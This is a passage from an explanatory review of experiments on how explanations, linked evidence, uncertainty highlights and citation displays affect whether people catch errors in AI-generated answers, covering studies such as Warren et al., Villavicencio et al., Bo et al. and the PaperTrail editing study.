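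Giving readers both passages and an explanation did not solve the problem either. When the explanation was wrong, readers with both were right 43% of the time, not significantly better than the 35% with the explanation alone and below the 54% with passages alone. They also saved no time, taking 2.7 minutes per claim. With only 16 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in either direction.

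### An explanation with the evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result for explanations. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts, half of them wrong, on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The window showing the verdict had two evidence documents, which participants could click to open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and the third saw no explanation, only the verdict and a certainty score. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

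| | Explained verdict | Explained certainty | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used a right verdict | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the system's verdicts, whether right or wrong, and d′ was about 1.0 in each group. This conflicts with the other three experiments, in which explanations made people accept more wrong output. Warren and colleagues think the results differ because their participants had access to the evidence. Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, and only three of the 208 never opened any.

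This account is plausible for the CSIRO study, where readers with an explanation had no source to check, and for the chatbot study, where the links led to whole web pages. It fits the GPT-3.5 experiment less well, because readers given both passages and an explanation still followed many wrong verdicts. However, they had ten paragraphs of almost 190 words each, and it may be easier to check a wrong explanation against a shorter document.

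The task could also account for some of the difference. In a pilot, people had concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so instead of asking whether the claim was true, Warren and colleagues asked people to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Anyone in doubt can easily choose "do more research" without saying that the AI is wrong, so how often people choose it is not quite a measure of how often they detect errors.

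Even in this study, the explanations changed what people read. About 83% of the group without an explanation opened both documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with explanations. The groups with explanations relied on right and wrong verdicts about as often as the group without, perhaps because the explanations quoted the most relevant parts of the evidence. But if an explanation quotes selectively, a contradicting sentence could be in the document the reader didn't open. One participant wrote that the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic, but readers can spot errors this way only if the reasoning itself is flawed.

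### Automatic verdicts in use

Some tools go further and check a claim automatically, so the reader starts with a verdict. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) observed how people use these verdicts when they can also check claims themselves. FYI is a browser extension for articles that draw on a dataset. Its Auto Check feature writes and runs code on the data, then shows a verdict with a confidence score, a chart and a written explanation. The same side panel has an AI chat, a table of the raw data and a tool for building charts by hand.

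The 22 participants, all with university degrees and mostly comfortable with charts, had half an hour to check an article about the film industry against data on 1,724 films. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues had put six claims in the article, of which three were true, two were misleading and one couldn't be settled from the data.

Most participants didn't simply accept the verdict. Nine tended to start with an AI tool and then confirm the result by hand, six started by hand and used AI as a supplement, and four did both at once. Participants opened the chart builder 55 times after Auto Check had finished, to test its conclusion. Thirteen said that the AI makes the first assessment and they make the final decision.

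Their decisions were only slightly better than the tool's. The table covers the 79 verdicts where the researchers could compare both with their own judgement.

| Type of claim | Verdicts | Auto Check agreed with the researchers | Participants agreed with the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Not possible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |
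| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

Both were nearly perfect on the true claims and missed about half of the misleading ones. Most of the mistakes came from one claim. Dramas have the highest average rating in the data, and the article concluded from this that audiences everywhere prefer serious storytelling. A chart of average ratings confirms the first part but gives no evidence for or against the second. The colour matches in the highlighting experiment failed in a similar way, because every fact was present and the error was in the conclusion.

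Ten of the 22 participants treated a chart they had built themselves as enough evidence to stop checking. Such a chart independently checks a calculation, and it exposed some of Auto Check's errors, but a reader who tests only the number will confidently accept the drama claim. Participants' confidence averaged 6.6 out of 7 when they judged a claim true.

The study had no group without Auto Check, so it can't show whether the automatic verdicts made people better or worse at finding errors. Participants and the tool may have missed the same claim because the verdict influenced the participants or because the claim was hard.

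Participants' trust in the verdicts depended heavily on agreement between tools. They felt sure when Auto Check, the chat and a chart agreed, and became suspicious when two tools gave different correlations for the same data. Auto Check and the chat both run on GPT-4.1 and can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Two participants nevertheless checked one AI tool against the other instead of against the data.

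One participant stopped using Auto Check for the rest of the session after it gave a wrong verdict at the start. Another found building charts "too much of a mental task", which left them mainly the AI tools to rely on.

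## Flagging the claims most likely to be wrong

Links, passages and explanations make each check quicker, but a reader with 20 claims and two minutes still has to choose which ones to check. Flags are meant to help her choose. If they are accurate and she checks what they mark, she can find most of the errors in a fraction of the time it would take to check every claim. Experiments on whether flags help readers find more errors have had conflicting results.

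### Where a flag comes from

Developers can base a flag on four kinds of evidence.

| Basis of the flag | What it measures | Errors it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word probabilities | How likely the model was to write this word at this point | False words that the model was almost certain to write |
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives when a prompt asks how sure it is | Errors in claims that the model rates highly |
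| Agreement among repeated answers | How often the model makes the same claim when it answers again | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Check against sources | Whether the source text supports the claim | Errors in the source itself |

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turn these probabilities into a score for each word by averaging the logarithms for its pieces:

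uncertainty = 1 − exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the word's n pieces. Suppose a model writes "capercaillie" in three pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 (invented figures). Their natural logarithms average −0.30, and exp(−0.30) is 0.74, so the word's uncertainty is 26%. A one-piece word with a probability of 0.5 has an uncertainty of 50%. Both words start with a piece of probability 0.5, but the long one gets a milder flag because its later pieces were easy to predict.

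A low probability means the model had other options, which may have been just as good. To report an increase in chicks per hen, the model could write "rose", "increased" or "went up", each with a probability of about a third. Whichever word it picks will score about 67%, although the claim is equally true with all three. But a wrong figure can have a probability of 0.95 if the model has learned it.

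*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in code. A new variable could have many names, so a model gives each one a low probability, which a programmer may mistake for a sign of error. In one of the paper's examples, the low-probability highlight falls on a function's name, which is fine, while the real mistake is a 1 that should be −1.

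Flagging a whole claim also requires combining the uncertainty scores of its words. In "Harvey came ashore as a Category 5 storm", the average could be low even if the model was unsure of the "5", because it was confident about the other seven words. Using the highest score instead would flag many correct claims just because the model could have used a different verb.

Stated confidence avoids the problem of synonyms, because the model rates the claim or the answer as a whole, usually from 0% to 100%. But Villavicencio and colleagues note that models often give high ratings to wrong answers.

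Software measures agreement by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether each claim recurs. A claim that changes from one answer to the next is probably a guess. In *SpanUQ* (2026), annotators used outside references to check 2,000 short stretches of text from answers by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model. Of the 291 stretches with an uncertainty of at least 0.5, 77.7% were wrong, compared with 8.6% of the other 1,709. The errors in the second group had lower uncertainty because the model had repeated them in every answer.

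Together, these figures imply that about 226 of the 373 errors (61%) had high uncertainty, compared with only 4% of the correct stretches. Flagging text at that threshold would rarely mark correct stretches, but it would miss nearly four in ten errors.

Checking claims against sources, which produces the support labels described earlier, can catch an error that the model repeats every time. But the detector may still miss errors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) is a collection of texts in which people marked the errors. A prompt-based detector found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 marked passages, or 74.9%. GPT-5.4 classified the misses and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. Excluding those cases would raise the detection rate to about 89%, but that figure depends on GPT-5.4's judgment of which annotations were wrong.

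Finding part of an error is also an easy standard to meet. On average, the detector marked 23 extra words when it marked too much text, enough to include a correct neighbouring claim, and left out 31 words when it marked too little. The 74.9% excludes flags on text with no errors, which also take up the reader's time.

### What a flag saves and what it misses

To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose an answer contains 20 claims, 2 of them wrong. A flag marks 70% of the wrong claims and 15% of the right ones. Each check takes 30 seconds, and readers catch 80% of the errors in the claims they check.

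| | Check every claim | Check only the flagged claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims checked | 20 | 1.4 wrong + 2.7 right = 4.1 |
| Time | 10 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Errors caught | 1.6 of 2 (80%) | 1.12 of 2 (56%) |

Checking only the flagged claims takes about 2 minutes instead of 10 and catches 56% of the errors instead of 80%. A reader who spent the same 2 minutes checking claims at random would catch about 16%.

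About two thirds of the flagged claims are correct, because correct claims greatly outnumber wrong ones. A reader who rejected every flagged claim without checking would catch 70% of the errors, more than the reader who checks, but would also reject 2.7 correct claims. About 4% of the unflagged claims are wrong, compared with 10% of all claims in the answer. The unflagged claims still contain 0.6 of the 2 errors, which a reader who checks only the flagged claims will miss.

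A more sensitive flag would miss fewer errors but take more of the reader's time. If it marked 90% of the wrong claims and 40% of the right ones, the reader would check 9 claims in four and a half minutes and catch 72% of the errors. With a flag that had the rates from *SpanUQ*, the reader would check about 2 claims in about a minute and catch 48%.

Whether these flags improve checking depends on what the reader would have done without them. The original flag raises the share of errors caught from 0% to 56% for someone who would have checked nothing, but lowers it from 80% to 56% for someone who would have checked everything. The example also assumes that readers check the flagged claims and compare them with the evidence as carefully as before, neither of which is certain.

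### Two favourable early results

In the first experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 90 people had to pick the SUV with more cargo space for its length from each of several pairs, for use by a delivery business. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5.

People using the tool were faster, and they did about as well as the others when its information was reliable. In the last pair, the tool tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the SUV with the most space look like it had the least, and people relied too much on the wrong figure.

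In a second experiment, some users saw colour highlights on information that might be wrong, based on the model's confidence. The highlights substantially increased how often people spotted wrong information and improved their decisions overall, while most other measures stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence that flags can improve error detection. The task also suited highlighting, because a decision depended on a few numbers that readers could search for again if they doubted them.

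Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlight on 30 programmers who were correcting code written by OpenAI's Codex model. One kind marked the tokens the model had been least likely to write, and the other marked the tokens a programmer would most likely have to change. With the second kind, participants finished faster, made more targeted edits and rated the highlights as more useful. The low-probability highlights were no better than no highlights on several measures.

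To predict the edits, the researchers asked nine other programmers to fix the code from five tasks, with six people on each task. A token's score was the share of those six who changed it. The main experiment used three of these tasks with the same code, so the highlights showed participants where earlier programmers had found mistakes. Few products could flag mistakes in a new answer that accurately. Vasconcelos and colleagues call their model a proof of concept and suggest training a general one on records of programmers' edits.

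The study therefore shows that good flags can save time and that word probabilities may not be good enough for choosing what to flag. The gains were in speed and in where people edited, which doesn't show that people caught more errors.

### Marks on words, steps or the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how much of an answer a mark should cover. They recruited 192 people in the US, nearly all with university degrees and none with medical jobs, to answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

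They were in four groups of 48, which all read the same answers with different marks:

- **No marks.** The answer appeared as plain text.
- **Words.** A red background grew darker as a word's probability fell, and hovering over a word showed its exact score. Participants could also set a threshold so that only the more uncertain words stayed marked.
- **Reasoning steps.** A diagram broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score based on the model's own estimate.
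- **Whole answer.** A bar showed one uncertainty score, which the model had also stated itself.

The first two rows of the table are the researchers' estimates across all eight questions. The next two come from a separate analysis of right and wrong AI answers within each group, so they don't match the first two exactly. The last two are approximate, calculated from those figures using the formulas in the first section.

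| | No marks | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Right AI answers accepted | 82.0% | 88.1% | 81.6% | 76.8% |
| Wrong AI answers rejected (error detection) | 52.8% | 41.7% | 49.4% | 43.7% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| c (higher means rejecting less) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

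None of the marks improved accuracy. People who saw marks on words agreed with the AI more often, a statistically significant difference. They were as good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones as the group without marks, so the red words seem to have made them more willing to accept answers in general.

Error detection was lower in all three groups with marks, but the size of the drop is uncertain. For marks on words, detection fell by 11 percentage points in the analysis shown here and by about 6 in another set of estimates from the same paper. The researchers found no significant evidence that the marks had a different effect on agreement with right answers than on agreement with wrong ones.

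Participants checked outside sources less often when reasoning steps were marked. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI, but they agreed with it about as often as the group without marks and were about as accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have inspected the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence.

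The people who checked less were less confident in their own answers, averaging 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25 in the group without marks. A single score for the whole answer also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, to 4.09, without significantly changing agreement or the use of links. Confidence in the AI's answers was about the same in all four groups.

Some participants said the marks on words helped show what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise". Several participants complained that they couldn't tell how the software produced the scores, or noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers.

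### Highlights compared with a simple disclaimer

Word highlights had almost the opposite effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025). The researchers recruited 400 people in the US to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers.

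One group saw advice with words marked in strong red if their probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between 37% and 61%. A key on each page with advice explained the colours as "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain". A second group saw plain advice followed by a fixed disclaimer telling them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third group saw advice that only hinted at the answer, and a control group saw plain advice.

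The table covers only the LSAT questions, and only the cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer. About half of the advice was right. The last two rows are again approximate.

| | Plain advice | Highlights | Disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed right advice | 66% | 52% | 71% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 62% | 56% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
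| c (higher means rejecting less) | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Highlights raised the rejection of wrong advice by 18 points (p = 0.01). People also followed right advice less often, by 14 points, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The highlights mainly made people more suspicious and barely changed their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Reporting only error detection would have made the highlights look like a success.

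Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often. The ratio was 1.17 with plain advice, 1.35 with highlights and 1.62 with the disclaimer, and only the disclaimer's improvement was statistically significant. None of the interventions improved the ratio in the jar task, where people with highlights were less likely to adopt good advice in full (30% compared with 47%).

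The highlights had other drawbacks. On the LSAT questions, participants who saw them gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than after a right one. They also spent longer on the AI's advice than the control group did and rated it less accurate and less helpful.

A disclaimer is easy to add, but Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore it. It also doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong, so it can't help a reader choose which 4 of 20 claims to check. If it improved people's judgement on the LSAT questions, it probably did so by making them think about the advice a little longer or more critically.

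### What people like and what they notice

People often say they want confidence marks. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), 104 employees of a technology company rated several designs for marking the same AI answer about films starring Beyoncé. The answer was roughly half wrong and appeared beside the source paragraph. Participants preferred a version that coloured phrases from red to green according to how well they scored against the source. They said it made the answer easier to check, and they rated their trust in the AI higher than with plain text.

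The gain in trust is odd because half the answer was wrong. It may be reasonable if people were rating a system that flags its mistakes, but the added trust could mislead them if the marks on the next answer were less accurate. The study didn't measure whether people found more errors. Every design also used the same answer, so participants had already seen its mistakes when they rated most of the designs.

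In *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues separate what people prefer from how marks affect their impressions. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the US. Warren also led the experiment with fact-checking verdicts described in the previous section.

All eight interviewees thought it would be useful to know how confident a chatbot was. Most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact, though some found it vague because they didn't know how the software had calculated it. They disagreed about what a percentage meant:

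- the probability that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the source

Some interviewees switched between meanings of "confidence" in the same interview. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to.

In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong and had a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, icons for sources, icons with a confident or cautious sentence, or no indicator. Participants then rated its accuracy, how much they trusted the chatbot and their overall impression of it. They didn't have to act on the answer or check it, so the study didn't measure reliance or error detection.

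The indicators had small effects. Answers with a high-confidence indicator scored 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.62 for those with a low-confidence one. In the same groups, right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The indicators were unrelated to whether the answers were right, yet they changed people's impressions about as much as actual correctness did. Their effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

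Most interviewees preferred percentages, but in the experiment percentages led to the lowest initial trust and simple labels to the highest. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer mattered. Trust rose if the answer was right and dropped sharply if it was wrong.

A smaller study also suggests that people shown a score still want the evidence behind it. In *HILL*, Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) showed nine people mock-ups of a chatbot with features that might help them notice errors. Six named expandable links to sources among the most helpful features, and three named a coloured confidence score. Some made different assumptions about what went into the score. Five chose a slider that set the minimum confidence for information to appear in the answer, although one called it "more of a toy".

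### Why the results disagree

The most direct explanation is that some flags were more accurate than others. In the code experiment, highlights based on other programmers' corrections helped, while highlights based on word probabilities didn't, even though the code and tasks were the same. Villavicencio and colleagues chose answers without considering how good the uncertainty scores were, because they wanted the marks to resemble those of current models. They also balanced the questions by how uncertain the model was. If high uncertainty was as common among the right answers as among the wrong ones, nobody could have used the marks to tell them apart.

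Inaccurate flags can't explain everything, because Spatharioti and colleagues found a benefit with marks that were also based on the model's confidence. Those marks could point to a single wrong figure. But an LSAT answer can be wrong because its argument doesn't follow, even if every word is a natural choice, and then there is no single word to mark.

The difficulty of the task matters too, since a flag only shows readers where to look. A shopper who doubts a car's cargo space can look up the number again, but a layperson who doubts a medical claim may not be able to judge the evidence. One participant in the medical study reported carefully checking answers with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. On the LSAT questions, people got 36% right before seeing any advice, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

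If readers in the 20-claim illustration caught only half of the errors they checked, instead of 80%, they would catch 35% of all errors with the same flags, instead of 56%. Better evidence beside each flagged claim would then help more than better flags. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly conclude that, on complex questions, marks need to come with support that helps people understand what they are checking.

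A third explanation is that readers assume unmarked text is correct. This could be why they agreed more with answers when individual words were marked, because a fluent wrong answer can consist mostly of words the model was likely to write, which go unmarked. A reader who sees a few adjectives marked in red but no marks on the main claim has a reason to accept the claim. The threshold setting may have made this worse by letting participants hide milder marks. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that marks on words reassure people about the rest of the answer.

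In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the same kind of mark made people more suspicious. Their participants had already committed to an answer, and the analysis covered only cases where the AI disagreed with it. Red words in the advice may have given them a reason to keep their first answer. The medical participants had no earlier answer to keep, and may have taken unmarked words as a reason to trust the AI. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also differed in their questions, colours and instructions.

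None of these experiments separately measured how often readers caught unflagged errors, so there is no direct evidence that people assume unmarked claims are correct. The risk is still large enough to consider in a design, because at the rates in *SpanUQ* about 39% of errors would be unmarked. A reader who normally checks claims that surprise her could miss more of these errors if she comes to rely on the colours instead.

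An interface can reduce this ambiguity by showing whether an unmarked claim passed a check or never had one. Participants in a study by Do and colleagues saw both kinds of display. One coloured the whole answer, with green for text that scored well, and the other marked only phrases with a score below 0.5, which leaves the reader to guess what unmarked text means. However, a wrong claim marked green looks safer than one with no mark. If the colour comes only from word probabilities or agreement among answers, green means that the model was consistent, but a reader could easily think someone had checked the claim.

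## Getting readers to open the evidence and act on it

Linked evidence and flags help only readers who open the evidence and act on what they find. A reader may never look at the passage behind a claim, or she may look, come to doubt the claim and still leave it in her report because she doesn't have time to fix it.

### How assistants display citations

In July 2025, Ouyang and Narechania asked nine AI assistants the same 30 questions and recorded how each displayed its sources (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 2026).

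| Feature | Assistants that had it (of 9) |
| --- | --- |
| References inside the text of the answer | 9 |
| References in a sidebar | 6 |
| References in a footer | 5 |
| References in a header | 2 |
| Click to open the source | 9 |
| Hover for a preview | 7 |
| Select text to cite or quote it | 3 |

ChatGPT put clickable links within the answer, DeepSeek marked sources with small numbers, and Grok and Gemini added a sidebar. NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a user's own documents, was not in the comparison, but its source panel is like the ranked list Xu and colleagues used as their baseline. These designs may have changed since.

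In 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search pages, initially displayed up to three sources on a desktop computer, with a button for the rest. On a phone, readers might see no sources until they tapped "Show more".

The number of citations varies even more than their position. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Qwen cites an average of 6.5 sources per question and Grok cites 52. Even at the 25 seconds per linked check assumed earlier, checking 52 citations would take almost 22 minutes. Other answers give readers no sources to open. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 (9%) cited nothing, while the rest cited 8.5 sources on average.

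Companies have a reason to add citations whether or not anyone opens them. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of AI systems that search the web, users preferred answers with more citations.

### How often people open sources

Ouyang and Narechania also asked 12 undergraduates to use all nine assistants. The students had to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, so they had a reason to check, but the instructions didn't mention the references. Hover and click rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was still high, mostly above 4 out of 5.

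The paper doesn't state the denominator for these rates. If 12% is the share of references opened, students opened about one of the 9.5 that ChatGPT gave per answer. If it is the share of answers checked, they checked about one in eight. The high satisfaction is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many answers were wrong. A student who knows why leaves change colour in autumn can reasonably accept a correct explanation without opening a reference.

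*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), uses a much larger dataset of a month of web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. The participants were doing their own searches rather than a task set by a researcher.

| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | |
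| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

About 18% of the searches produced an overview, so the 1% amounts to perhaps 100 to 200 clicks among all 900 people in a month. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only clicks on the first three sources and collected the overviews in April, when Google may have cited different pages than in March.

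People may also leave a search page because its overview answered an easy question. Chapekis and colleagues found that the differences in clicking results and ending sessions remained after they accounted for the query's length and form and for individual habits, but they can't say that the overviews caused the differences. The data also don't show how many of the unopened sources would have revealed an error. They do show that people rarely click through to a web page, so a design that relies on them doing so will rarely help them.

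### The PaperTrail study

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether a more detailed display of evidence changes what people do with an answer. They used PaperTrail, the tool that splits answers and research papers into claims, and recruited unpaid participants from among scientists and engineers at NASA. The participants edited two drafts of about 300 words, each written by a language model. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration. The other defended one of those papers against critical reviewers, as if the participant had written the paper.

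While editing, participants could ask a chatbot about the papers. Each person had PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source citations for the other, and the order varied. With ordinary citations, clicking a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer showed the exact source text. With PaperTrail, clicking a claim showed the matching claim from the papers and its evidence. PaperTrail also marked unsupported claims and omissions. Both versions used Gemini to answer questions.

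To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the draft each participant kept:

text kept = 1 − (word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)

The number of word edits is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the final text. Dividing it by the length "normalises" it, which makes long and short texts comparable. Before counting, software removed common words such as "the", kept negations such as "not" and treated different forms of a word as the same. A score of 1 means that the participant made no edits that the measure counts.

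Suppose a draft consists of the sentence "Feeding raised chicks per hen by 35%", and an editor changes the figure to 130%. One of the six words other than "by" has changed, so the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Text kept (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Reported confidence (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
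| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks on evidence features | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.137 |
| Questions to the chatbot | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.438 |

PaperTrail lowered trust by about half a point, but with either design participants kept about three quarters of the draft and were about equally confident in their edits and the final text. The extra clicks with PaperTrail could be due to chance, and some may reflect confusion about an unfamiliar interface.

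Martin-Boyle and colleagues interpret the drop in trust as healthy caution, but it could partly be annoyance. Usability fell by a similar amount, and for both versions, people who found the interface more usable also trusted the model more (correlations of 0.74 and 0.73). The trust questions were about the model, not the interface, but the researchers acknowledge that participants may not have separated the two.

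With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was 0.06. The researchers suggest this may be because PaperTrail made some people more trusting and others less, but correlations among 26 people are imprecise.

### Clutter and time pressure

The instructions suggested 20 minutes per task, and more than half of the participants cited lack of time as an obstacle. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Another didn't believe everything the chatbot wrote but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand", and so decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

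The system's slowness left participants even less time. Answers took 90 seconds on average, so asking four new questions would use up 6 of the 20 minutes, though participants could avoid the wait by choosing from a list of prepared questions. One participant called the response times "excruciatingly slow".

PaperTrail also filled the screen with three panels, each with sections that scrolled separately. A participant with a small laptop found the interface cluttered and could read only a line or two at a time in some windows. Many participants still valued the idea of tracing claims to their sources, and one asked for more help finding the original context, because language models often cause errors by removing it.

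A less obvious obstacle was that PaperTrail checked the chatbot's answers, while participants were editing a separate draft. Someone who found an unsupported claim in an answer had to check whether the draft made the same claim and, if so, rewrite it. Marking unsupported claims in the draft itself would have removed the need to search for them, but the study can't show whether people would then have edited more.

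The results probably also overstate how much people engage with evidence, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished. Some of the 12 had typed gibberish or had given up on the evidence because the system was slow, but others had finished each task in under ten minutes without using the evidence features. Excluding them makes sense when comparing two displays, but people who never open the evidence are a large part of the problem in ordinary use.

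### What the editing score misses

How much people edit a draft is a poor guide to whether they missed errors. Suppose the software removes the common words from a 300-word draft, leaving 180, and two of the draft's figures are wrong.

| What the editor does | Text kept | Wrong figures left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects both figures and changes nothing else | 0.99 | 0 |
| Adds a paragraph with 60 counted words and corrects nothing | 0.75 | 2 |
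| Changes nothing | 1.00 | 2 |

The careful editor looks almost as reliant on the model as the editor who did nothing. The editor who only added a paragraph matches the PaperTrail average and seems to have relied on the model least.

One participant in the study made no edits but questioned the chatbot to test its accuracy. The score counts that as complete reliance. Another person might leave a passage unedited because PaperTrail raised no warning about it, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues call informed delegation. Whether that is sensible depends on how often PaperTrail misses errors.

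Nobody planted errors in the drafts or graded the final texts, so the number of errors participants fixed is unknown. The result shows only that PaperTrail didn't detectably change how much people rewrote. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.29, so a study with 26 people could have missed a modest change.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lowering trust isn't enough to change behaviour when people are short of time. This is plausible and fits the participants' accounts. But the score doesn't measure whether an edit was good or pointless, so participants may have made better or worse corrections with PaperTrail without making more of them.

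### Quotations that need no click

An inline quotation shows readers the evidence without requiring them to open a source, which most people seem not to do. The CSIRO experiment indirectly supports this design, because its readers caught the most errors when they had passages, though they had to open a panel to see them. The researchers excluded people who rarely opened the panel, and a quotation already on the screen might help some of them.

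He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested what happens when source details are always visible. They asked 394 people in the US to write a short essay on a controversial topic, such as gene editing of embryos, with help from a chatbot. One group saw no sources. The other four groups saw the same source details (a title, a website and a snippet of text), but the placement differed by group.

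| Design | When the details appear | Hovers per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsible list | After a click on a button | 3.8 |
| Hover card | When the pointer is on a citation | 5.2 |
| Footer | Always, below each answer | 26.7 |
| Sidebar | Always, level with the citation | 24.0 |

People hovered over sources about five times as often when the details were always visible. Some of these hovers may be accidental, because a moving pointer is more likely to cross a large card than a small number. Clicks were rare in every design, from 0.32 per person with hover cards to 0.85 with the collapsible list. The preview may have given people enough information, or made them feel they had already checked.

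People who saw sources in a footer or sidebar reported learning less than people who saw no sources when there were few citations, but more when there were many. Based on the published estimates, the groups would report equal learning at roughly 25 citations. The sidebar also moved people further toward agreement with the position in their essay question. Since so few people opened the sources, a sidebar can apparently persuade people who haven't checked any of them.

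In a follow-up experiment with 372 people, He and Liu (*Seeing to Think?*, 2026) used software to score the essays for critical thinking. As citations increased, people with the sidebar scored higher than those with the other designs. Hover cards worked best for quick checks during writing. The results support keeping sources in view, but neither experiment measured whether readers caught more wrong claims. A snippet that describes a web page also may not be the passage that supports a given claim.

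### Opening the evidence for important claims

Showing a quotation under all 20 claims would bring back the clutter that bothered PaperTrail's users. An interface could show evidence only for the most important claims and link to the rest. Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a version of this that gives simple source links for straightforward questions and the full display of claims and evidence for complex or controversial ones.

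To choose the claims, a designer needs to know what people want to check themselves. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* by interviewing 12 peer reviewers and surveying 203 who had published at a leading conference on human-computer interaction or AI. Fewer than 5% of those contacted completed the survey, so the respondents may care more about citations than most reviewers do.

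For each of seven kinds of citation, the surveyed reviewers reported how thoroughly they check unfamiliar sources and how much of the checking they would give to AI, on a scale from none to all. The table compares the other six kinds with background citations.

| What the citation supports | How thoroughly reviewers check it | How much they would leave to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A method that the authors used | More | Less |
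| A theory that they applied | More | Less |
| Data for a comparison | More | No clear difference |
| A statement about related work | More | No clear difference |
| A criticism of the cited paper | No clear difference | Less |
| Other data or information | No clear difference | No clear difference |

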